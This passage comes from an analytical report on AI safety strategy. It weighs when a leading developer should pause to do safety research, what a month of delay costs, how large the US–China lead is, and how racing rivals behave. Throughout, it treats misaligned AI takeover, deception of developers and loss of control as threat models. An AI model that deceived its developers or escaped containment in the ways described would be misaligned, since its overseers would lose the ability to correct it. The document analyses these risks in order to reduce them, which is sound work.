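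The advantage of pausing early depends on the assumptions that research is equally productive throughout and that all early knowledge still applies to stronger models. Gan relaxes each assumption. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, the best time to pause is still the start. If instead half of early knowledge no longer applies by the end, the best time moves to month 2.1, but the benefit of waiting is negligible. If both happen, the best time is month 9.2, and pausing then leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

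In this scenario, starting the pause too early adds about three percentage points of risk. Starting too late could be worse, since in the basic version even a pause with extra safety research raises the risk if it begins after month 16.7. These dates depend on the length of the takeoff period. If it lasted 36 months, the best time to start the pause with rising productivity and fading knowledge would be month 26.1, and pausing at the beginning of the takeoff instead would leave about six percentage points more risk.

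Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a much sharper rise in productivity. He divides safety work into the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and the period after developers have AGI but before they deploy it widely. Before AGI, researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for its failures, adjust it directly and use it to speed up their own work. Progress slows again as they use up the easiest improvements.

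The table shows the yearly rates that Bostrom assumes. The last column converts them into the monthly rate used in the illustration.

| Phase | Length | Risk removed per year | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: before AGI | 0 to 20 years, depending on the scenario | 5 or 10% | 0.004 or 0.009 |
| 2a: first work on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% | 0.100 |
| 2b: continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 0.024 |
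| 2c: slower progress | 5 years | 5 or 10% | 0.004 or 0.009 |
| 2d: fundamental research | No end | 2% | 0.002 |

On these figures, a month just after AGI arrives removes at least 11 times as much risk as a month before it. The first 12 months with the real system remove 43 percent of the risk, close to the illustration's 45 percent. But the first 3.6 months alone remove about 30 percent, compared with about 16 percent under the illustration's constant k of 0.05. An adviser who accepts the phases will therefore value the first few months of a lead more, and later months less, than the illustration implies.

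Bostrom also points out that safety work both makes a system safer and shows people how safe it already is. A single rate combines these two benefits, although a test that shows a model is dangerous can be valuable even if it doesn't make the model safer.

The two models also treat the danger of waiting differently. In Bostrom's model, an AGI system adds no risk of AI catastrophe while researchers study it, because that risk comes from launching it. In Gan's, the strongest AI model has a state hazard of about 0.6 a month at the end of the takeoff period, which would mean a 45 percent chance of catastrophe if that rate lasted a month. A late pause therefore makes sense only if developers can keep a very capable system contained while they work on it. If they can, they should probably save much of the lead for that stage, when research conditions are best.

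The AI Futures Project also favours late delay. It objects to fixed limits on research computing power because most of the delay they cause comes at low levels of capability, when AI is less dangerous and less useful for safety work. It makes an exception if rivals can easily steal models or copy their abilities, because time spent at lower capability then gives rivals less to take.

### Judgements at different lead times

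Of Greenblatt's plans A to D, plan A allows about ten years for safety work and plan C allows a few months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft by Greenblatt and a co-author on how to use the time in plan C, in which a responsible company leads by one to 12 months. The two think misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice. In plan D, the safety team may be unable to stop the company from training stronger systems, so there may be no lead to use for safety work.

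The draft recommends pausing when AI systems can take over both AI research and continuing safety work, provided that people can first make them trustworthy. Pausing earlier would waste scarce time on weaker assistants. Building more capable systems before pausing would usually help little, because people would have to hold those systems back until they understood the results. The company should spend most of its lead on this pause but keep some in reserve, since the AI systems that take over will also need time to work safely. The company has to accept some risk of losing control before it reaches this point.

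Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also worries about having little time. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions. His version of plan A would use a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until around 2040.

These judgements suggest that a few months may leave a lot of risk, but they do not give a value of k. "Most likely" could mean 45 percent or 80 percent. The plans also differ in more than time, because a government willing to arrange a ten-year delay would probably demand better security and pay for more research. If somebody gives a lower risk for plan A than for plan C, part of the difference reflects the government's greater commitment rather than the extra time.

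The most pessimistic view is that k is close to zero for any lead a developer could realistically get. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that humanity could probably align superintelligence (ASI) with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Scientists normally learn which theories are wrong when experiments fail, but extra months of study would not let them retry after the decisive failure with ASI, because no one would survive to learn from it.

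This argument is strongest for failures that appear only in systems powerful enough to take over. Researchers can repeat experiments on weaker models as often as they like, but how much that helps depends on how much of the knowledge carries over to stronger ones. Gan's assumption about fading knowledge is meant to capture this. Losing half the knowledge reduces the benefit of a year's pause at the start from 60 to 44 percentage points. Someone who accepts the pessimistic argument would expect to lose nearly all of the knowledge at the last step.

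### Evidence from automated safety research

AI systems can already do some safety research, which might make a month of lead worth more than it used to be. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known problems, including deception, compliance with harmful requests and flattering agreement with users. For up to 48 hours, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents at a time read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results.

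For each problem, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests without making the model much less capable. A separate test, hidden from the agents, measured whether the improvement generalized. The best method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten problems, and the gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour, compared with 150 dollars for a human researcher. The setup favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, a developer could run a great many such attempts in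 a month.

The study measures how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score a method closes, not how much the method reduces the hazard. Closing half the gap on a deception test does not halve the chance that a stronger model deceives its developers and takes over. Even the larger models in the main tests were far from the most capable systems. Chen and colleagues chose the ten problems partly because each had tests that could show whether a fix worked, and they contrast these problems with harder tasks, such as supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

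On those harder tasks, automation may even mislead developers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. A developer would then wrongly believe that it had made its next model safe. The return on lead has to measure the fall in actual risk, but the developer's estimate of that risk could fall much faster. If false confidence led the developer to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, the extra research would have increased the danger.

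Research involves deciding which ideas are worth pursuing as well as testing them. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton ask whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. *rTaste* (2026) cites it as one of several recent tests of research judgement.

*TASTE* concerns the quality of a model's judgement and does not estimate how much risk any proposal would remove. Where models judge poorly, people could become the bottleneck. If agents can run a thousand times as many experiments but people still have to choose the problem and check the answer, k will not rise a thousandfold.

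### Asking for a rate

The adviser can get a more useful figure by asking each expert directly. The questions should cover the same event and period as the zero-lead risk, and they should specify when the extra months come and what share of the developer's resources goes to safety. It also helps to ask about two lengths of delay. Suppose an invented expert gives a risk of 25 percent with no lead, 20 percent after three months and 15 percent after 12. The average rate over the year is

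k = ln(25 / 15) / 12 ≈ 0.043

However, the rate is 0.074 over the first three months and 0.032 over the other nine. Like Bostrom, this expert expects early gains, and would therefore lose less from a short lead than the yearly average implies.

When experts cannot give a rate, a range from 0.02 to 0.14 per month covers the three ways of using a pause in Gan's scenario. After 12 months, 79 percent of the zero-lead risk would remain at the lowest rate and 19 percent at the highest. The analysis should also include lower rates, both for work done long before AGI and for experts who think that studying weak models teaches little about strong ones. Each expert's rate should be paired with their own estimate of zero-lead risk, because people who think catastrophe is almost certain often do so because they expect safety research to fail.

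## Pricing a month of delay

Each month of lead used for safety research delays the benefits of advanced AI by a month. During that month, some people will die of diseases that advanced AI could have cured, other dangers will continue, and customers will get less from AI companies. The adviser has to express this harm in units of catastrophe probability to compare it with the reduction in risk. The danger from AI models already running doesn't belong in this estimate, because a return on lead like the illustration's 5 percent already has it subtracted. The danger that a rival catches up doesn't belong either, because it limits the available lead.

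### Deaths during the delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because people will still die of age and disease if superintelligence isn't built. About 170,000 people die every day, or 5.2 million a month, which is about 0.06 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion. If superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, avoiding a month of delay would save as many lives, on average, as lowering the risk of universal death by 0.06 percentage points.

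Bostrom's own calculation counts years of life. It takes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people alive now matter. The average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and half of humanity is older than about 30. Superintelligence might produce medicine that keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it still gives people more years on average when

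(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, so that people live 60 more years instead of 40, the limit falls to 33 percent. If those 60 years are also twice as good as present life, the limit is 67 percent.

A safety lead postpones superintelligence rather than preventing it, so these limits do not give a price, but the same numbers can. Bostrom assumes that people without superintelligence have a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which is 1 in 480 a month. Someone who dies during the month misses 1,400 years. The survivors lose nothing, because they live through the month and still have 1,400 years ahead of them. If the launch is safe, the average loss per person is

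1,400/480 − 1/12 ≈ 2.8 years

Each person would lose 1,400 years in a catastrophe, so a month of delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 2.8/1,400, or about 0.2 percentage points. If the gain is only 20 years, the break-even reduction is 0.07 points.

The price is lower when the launch is riskier, because someone who dies during the delay loses a smaller chance of a long life. It is 0.15 points at a 25 percent risk and 0.05 points at a 75 percent risk. It reaches zero at 97 percent, and above that people live longer by waiting, even if safety research achieves nothing. For simplicity, the illustration gives all five experts the same price, although on Bostrom's view the most pessimistic expert should use a lower one.

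Bostrom's 0.2 points is more than three times the 0.06 points from the count of deaths. His figure is higher because he spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today will die decades from now. For a lead of a year or less, the current death rate probably gives the better estimate.

The price also differs between people. By Bostrom's method, it is about 1.7 points for someone who expects to live five more years and 0.13 points for someone who expects to live 60. Bostrom therefore thinks that old, sick and poor people generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off raises the price. Someone who believes that life beyond about 70 adds little would set a lower price. Bostrom replies that this belief probably comes from the poor health and loneliness common in old age today. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over,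 more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Bostrom considers the risk that everyone dies, while this report also counts takeovers that leave people alive as catastrophes. Including them barely changes the price of a month of delay if the survivors live ordinary lives, because they still lose 97 percent of the years at stake.

### Criticism of the person-affecting price

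Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* criticised its choice of values more than its arithmetic. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that counting years of life leaves out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world they can understand, and the survival of humanity. He also expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for speed, even though it says it supports no particular policy.

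Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is only one part of a more complicated morality, and that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the options. He also argued that concern for family roughly cancels out, since people who want a safer future for their grandchildren may also want an earlier cure for their parents. This argument covers families but not the wish that humanity should last, which Bostrom left for a separate analysis. Including this wish would lower the person-affecting price below 0.2.

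Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom's test excludes very slim chances, since it requires at least a 2.9 percent chance of success, but a gamble with a 5 percent chance of long life and a 95 percent chance of extinction passes. Most people who find that absurd are probably giving some weight to people who do not exist yet.

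The same reader argued that governments also give weight to future people, because almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if the people now alive went on to live happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and often leave their successors large debts. Both observations are consistent with governments caring about future people, but much less than about current citizens.

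### Future generations and other dangers

The impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live. Bostrom adopted it in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. As *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises it, the paper concluded that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. Suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years. One percent of that future is ten million years, so lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years. By the same reasoning, a month's delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by more than 1 in 12 billion, or about 0.00000001 percentage points.

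One reader of the 2026 paper doubted that people hold anything like the impersonal view. Birth rates are falling, political debate is mostly about the living, and people asked plainly in a survey by Schubert and colleagues did not consider extinction uniquely bad. This is good evidence about what voters want, but it cannot show that the view is mistaken. A government could also justify delay for a small reduction in risk without counting future people equally. If it cares about all future people together nine times as much as about everyone now alive, a catastrophe becomes ten times as bad, while a month of delay does about the same harm. The reduction in risk needed to justify that month then falls from Bostrom's 0.2 points to 0.02.

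The near-zero impersonal price also assumes that nothing else can destroy the future during the delay. Bostrom thinks aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. He also warns that AI just short of that level could make the world more dangerous by spreading the ability to make such weapons or by raising tension between states. To include these dangers, the adviser adds the monthly chance of an irreversible disaster that superintelligence would have prevented. If that chance were 0.1 percent a year, a figure invented for this example, it would add about 0.008 percentage points a month. That is small compared with the person-affecting price, but it would make up almost all of the impersonal price.

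Some harms do not grow steadily with the length of the delay. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it could push development into military programmes, or let unused computing power build up until progress resumes explosively. A short pause could also turn into a permanent ban. If a pause had a 1 percent chance of doing so, and the launch would otherwise have been safe, that chance alone would mean an expected loss of about 0.97 points on Bostrom's figures, equal to nearly five months of ordinary delay. On the impersonal view, the expected loss is similar if the ban would forfeit most of the future's value, and it is far larger than the harm of the delay itself.

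Bostrom thinks these dangers are smaller when a leading developer slows down alone, because such a pause ends once a competitor catches up. The adviser can list them separately as risks of the chosen method, rather than counting them against every month of delay.

### Lost services

Delay also means customers get better AI later, and safety research may use computing power that would otherwise have served them. Gan measures both losses, assuming that AI services become ten times as good over the takeoff period. In one of Gan's policies, the developer spends 12 months on safety research alone, then repeats its usual path of development while giving all spare computing power to safety. This policy loses 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two years, because customers receive nothing until month 30. Much of the loss therefore comes from how the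 developer uses its computers rather than from the delay itself.

Gan does not convert lost services into risk, but the economist Charles Jones (2025) gives a way to do so in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's economic output per person ($85,000).

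Suppose, as a hypothetical high-end case, that AI services at full speed would be worth as much as today's entire US economy in each of five years. Losing 13 percent of that value would cost about $55,000 per person, which is equivalent to 0.55 points of risk, or about 0.05 points for each of the 12 months of delay. If the services were worth a tenth as much, each month would be equivalent to about 0.005 points.

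The conversion also makes it possible to compare policies. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, this policy leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. Another version shortens the initial research to 7.5 months, during which customers still get no computing power, and then gives them about 39 percent of it. That version gives up only 4.1 percent of five-year services but leaves an 8 percent risk. Even in the upper case, the services it saves are worth less than 0.4 percentage points of risk, while it adds six points.

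A government might object that the official value of a life comes from small risks to individuals and may not apply to the end of humanity. Actual behaviour can also imply a different rate. Jones notes that the United States lost nearly 4 percent of its output while trying to limit a Covid-19 mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. That is roughly 13 percent of a year's output for each percentage point of risk, about a ninth of the official rate. At that rate, a delay would have to reduce risk by about nine times as much to make up for the lost services. Jones uses Covid-19 only as a rough benchmark and doubts that the country spent the right amount. Counting future generations has the opposite effect. When Jones adds one future generation the size of today's population, with lives worth twice the remaining life of an average American, survival becomes three times as valuable, and the reduction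 in risk needed to make up for the lost services falls to a third.

### Lost growth

Advanced AI could also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, asks how much extinction risk that is worth. In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year for as long as society runs it, but each year also carries a fixed risk of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI is therefore worth the danger as long as

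yearly risk × 6 ≤ 10%

The acceptable risk for avoiding a year of delay is about 1.7 percentage points, or 0.14 points for a month. This is an upper limit, because as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive.

The curvature of utility, written γ, measures how quickly extra consumption matters less as people get richer. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich they already are. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling. If AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year and γ is 1, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should not start at either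 value of γ.

In the richer model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble, as Bostrom does in his first calculation, and calculates the highest risk worth taking when the alternative is never to use AI. The table gives this limit for several benefits, including infinite consumption, which represents the most extreme economic success imaginable.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
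|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, while halving the death rate justifies a large one. Longer lives directly offset the chance of dying, so the ceiling on well-being from consumption does not limit their value. Bostrom's limits are so high because the benefit in that calculation is almost entirely longer life. An adviser who doubts that AI would extend lives, and expects mainly economic gains, should treat a month of delay as a much smaller loss.

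Jones uses the models to show which assumptions matter, and does not claim to settle whether society should stop AI. The limit moves from 2 to 35 percent with γ alone, which makes it less useful as a guide, but the choice of γ is not arbitrary. Much economic research favours values above 1, and Jones finds the results at 1 or below unappealing. Jones also acknowledges that the models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. People who think extinction is worse would accept less risk.

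The impersonal price of a month stays close to zero even if AI permanently enlarges the population by lengthening lives, because a month's delay postpones the larger population without preventing it. Jones finds that this larger population raises the limit above 90 percent if society gives distant generations nearly full weight and AI halves the death rate, which seems to contradict the impersonal view. However, that result again compares AI with no AI, rather than with AI a month later.

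### Choosing a price

The table puts the estimates in order, in percentage points of catastrophe probability per month and for a launch that carries little risk.

| Basis for the price | Price of a month |
|---|---|
| All future people, over a billion years | 0.00000001 |
| Lost services, if worth as much as today's US economy | 0.05 |
| Deaths at today's rate | 0.06 |
| People alive now, if superintelligence adds 20 years | 0.07 |
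| The illustration | 0.1 |
| Lost growth in Jones's simpler model | up to 0.14 |
| People alive now, if they could live 1,400 years | 0.2 |

The illustration treats a month of delay as equally bad as a 0.1-percentage-point rise in the risk of catastrophe, which is half of Bostrom's person-affecting figure. This value would suit someone who accepts his figures for lifespan but cares about all future generations together as much as about everyone alive today. For that person, a catastrophe is twice as bad, while the harm of a month's delay hardly changes.

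A decision-maker who finds the person-affecting and impersonal views equally plausible might also arrive at 0.1 by averaging 0.2 and zero. That average is less neutral than it looks, because vastly more is at stake on the impersonal view. If the decision-maker compares the stakes directly, the impersonal view determines the price almost regardless of how plausible it seems, and the price is close to zero. Bostrom mentions another approach, the "moral parliament", in which each moral view gets a limited share of influence however high the stakes are on that view, though the decision-maker still has to choose the shares.

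Evidence can narrow the uncertainty about parts of the price, such as how many people die each month or how soon new medicines would reach them, but it cannot establish how much a person who may never exist should count. People who study AI risk have no special authority on that question, so the adviser should not take the price from the experts who supply the zero-lead risk and the return on lead. The government or developers accountable for the decision should choose the price and state it openly. The adviser can repeat the calculations at zero and at 0.2 points to show how much the results depend on it.

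A government can test a monthly figure by scaling it to a year. If it would accept 0.1 percentage points of extra catastrophe probability to avoid each month of delay, it would accept 1.2 points to avoid 12 months. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, those 1.2 points amount to about 98 million deaths on average, compared with the 62 million people who die in an ordinary year. The 0.1-point figure is too high for a government that would refuse this exchange.

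## Establishing how much lead is available

A project can use only the months it has before a rival catches up. In the illustration, it has 12, close to the AI Futures Project's estimate for the United States. The group judges that American models are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. An adviser needs the catch-up time, which is much harder to measure than the current gap.

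### Measured leads

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into a single capability index. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months. It may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it could reach nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

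Other reports put the two countries almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7 percent performance gap, citing Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3 percent. Neither figure rules out a gap of several months, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have scored eight points below the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. That is about 5 percent of GPT-5.2's score of 152, but it corresponds to four months of progress. The percentage gap also varies between tests, and Ahmed cites an index on which the American lead is far wider, at 65 to 47.

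Measuring the lead in months has its own problems. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason. Capability also jumps from one release to the next, and a follower's model rarely matches one of the leader's earlier models exactly. The analyst has to compare it with the next model above or below, or fit a smooth line through the scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the smooth line.

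These jumps matter even more between companies. In May 2024, Google DeepMind went from about seven months behind the frontier trend on Epoch AI's index to slightly ahead of it. Later that year, OpenAI went from almost six months behind to more than one month ahead. Greenblatt's allowance of two to nine months for a leading company acting alone is therefore plausible, but a rival's next release could remove most of that lead. A company in that position should not plan on having the 12 months assumed in the illustration.

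### Why catching up takes longer than the gap suggests

Chinese companies could take longer than seven months to close a seven-month gap if American companies halted, because they make much of their progress by following the Americans and would have less to follow. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. The best-known method of following is distillation. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed this activity to three Chinese companies.

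Followers can also steal a model, buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old, or learn which ideas work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

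Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how copying lengthens the time a follower needs. Suppose the leader stops when it is ahead by a capability gap G. Each month, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount a, and copying closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. The follower draws level after

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a

The ratio u compares copying with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, it was advancing by a + δG a month, so it was G/(a + δG) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

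catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, this ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. Copying supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80 percent, of the follower's progress. The follower closes about 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and takes another six months to close the rest, because less remains to copy as the gap shrinks.

Gan takes both the lag and the year from the AI Futures Project, so the calculation shows what the group's estimate implies but does not confirm it. If copying supplied only half of the follower's progress, a six-month lag would mean 8.3 months of catch-up time, and with no copying it would mean six. ChinaTalk reports a separate estimate by the think tank IFP that American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation recovers about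 half of that lead. This supports a large role for copying, but it estimates how far behind China would be if it had not copied, not how long China would need to catch up from where it is now.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead longer than one that stops. In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research advances at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. The leader could match that pace by using 0.86 percent of its computing power for capability research instead of the usual 50 percent, and it would never fall behind. But its margin would shrink to almost nothing, leaving it almost no time to react if the follower sped up.

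### Ways to enlarge a lead

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies suggested they wanted the largest lead possible. Without a target, a government could keep enlarging its lead and never feel ready to use it.

A leader can try to get further ahead by moving faster, but it may have to give up safety work to do so, and the follower copies part of every advance. Extra computing power also adds less to the lead than it might seem to. If each doubling of the computing advantage adds the same number of months, IFP's figures imply about 3.25 months per doubling. By the same arithmetic, a leader that gave up half its computing power would lose only about three months. ChinaTalk makes a similar argument that the United States could restrict its own companies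 without losing the lead.

Most American proposals aim to slow the follower instead. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from limits on its Chinese competitors, claims that stricter export controls and action against distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It describes the present lead only as at least several months. The lower end is plausible, since IFP's estimate without distillation is 13 months. But at 3.25 months per doubling, the United States would need about 170 times as much computing power as China for a 24-month lead. Anthropic expects the Chinese chipmaker Huawei to produce only 2 percent as much computing power as the American company NVIDIA in 2027, but China also has access to foreign chips. Anthropic also argues that extra computing power leads to better algorithms, especially once AI does much of the research, which could widen the lead by more than 3.25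 months per doubling.

Gan compares the effects of slowing the follower's own research with those of slowing its copying. The last column gives the probability of a catastrophe in either country if the leader pauses for as long as it can, does safety research during the pause, and can end the danger from the follower once it finishes.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Risk after the longest possible pause |
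|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Own research is 25 percent slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Copying is half as fast | 14.9 months | 18% |

Halving the speed of copying would require both better security against theft and action against distillation. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state. If so, a company that races to superhuman AI may have it stolen by a rival almost immediately, and slowing down while improving security could leave it with a larger lead when it gets there. To limit distillation, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent, according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic still expects attackers to find ways around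 its measures, and hiding reasoning does little to protect the code a model writes, which a rival can see and test.

A company can also wait longer to release a finished model. If distillation saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies delay their releases by an extra six months, the Chinese companies go about six months without new American models to copy. The leading company gets time for testing and may keep its lead, though it earns less from customers in the meantime.

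The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain about one year by acting alone, and years or even decades through an agreement with its rival. But an agreement becomes harder to keep over time. In Gan's model, both countries stop capability research while their computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up secretly if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started two years later. Deterring the follower from cheating therefore requires more and more monitoring.

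In an example with invented payoffs, monitoring is worth its price to both countries until month 18.9. Halving the price extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement from starting. At the original price, committing both countries to the same safety research extends the date to month 25.5. Rivals that are more equal have less time to respond to cheating. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

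### How a lead changes a rival's behaviour

A lead may make both sides more careful or push the follower to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models how teams racing to build AI trade safety against speed. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

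Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ. The follower gains from doing so when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is the lead and e is the enmity, because this is the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to undercut it. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster.

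In this model, a longer lead never makes the leader less careful. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. Better information about everyone's capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows it is only just ahead has a strong reason to cut back on safety.

The follower in this two-team example never gambles, because it knows exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a race between two states in which success is uncertain. Each state gains technical knowledge at random times and chooses in every period whether to deploy the technology or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Deployment can also fail harmlessly, and then the race continues.

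A follower that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners on safety, so it waits. It also waits when enmity is only moderate, because losing is not bad enough to justify the danger. In both cases, a race with a clear leader is safer than a close one. But a hostile, fairly capable follower may deploy early because that gives it a real chance of winning. The leader may then take more risks too, and the danger falls if the follower catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare such a follower to a runner who is not quite far enough behind to give up and can win only by cheating.

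For a government facing a hostile rival, a slightly longer lead could therefore be worse than a close race, while a much longer one could be safer than either. The model does not determine how many months separate these cases. It does suggest that measures to slow a rival are more dangerous if they make the rival more hostile but leave it able to win.

Safety research can also encourage risk-taking. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, they hold back at first and later deploy a less powerful version. Research that lowers the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore increase the overall danger. Further improvements eventually reduce the danger, and they begin to do so sooner when enmity is high.

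### When the rival keeps racing

A careful leader can make its own AI safer, but the rival's AI can also escape control. Gan models a follower that starts six months behind, develops at full speed and gains safety knowledge at half the leader's usual rate. The table shows the combined probability of catastrophe if each country continues until its AI surpasses the best human experts, regardless of which country reaches that point first.

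| Leader's policy | Follower learns at half the usual rate | Follower learns at the full rate | Half rate, plus half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Slower pace throughout | 90% | 51% | 35% |

At the slower pace, the leader uses 7.7 percent of its computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety. If the follower learns nothing from the leader's safety work, the slower pace lowers the combined risk only from 99 to 90 percent, because the follower's AI is still very dangerous. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 35 percent. Sharing achieves little at full speed, because the leader has had too little time to learn much that is useful. A leader with a long lead may therefore do more good by publishing its safety methods than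 by adding a few months to its lead. However, the results of Stafford and colleagues are a reason to check whether safer methods would lead the follower to deploy sooner.

The danger is much smaller if the first country to finish can end the threat from the other, for example with a defensive intervention. The risk is then 80 percent with a race and 29 percent with a 12-month pause and extra safety research. The value of an agreement also depends largely on this assumption. If both countries pause for 24 months, the risk is about 7 percent when the winner can end the threat and 79 percent when it cannot. The illustration includes only the danger from the leader's own AI, so it fits best when the winner can contain the follower.

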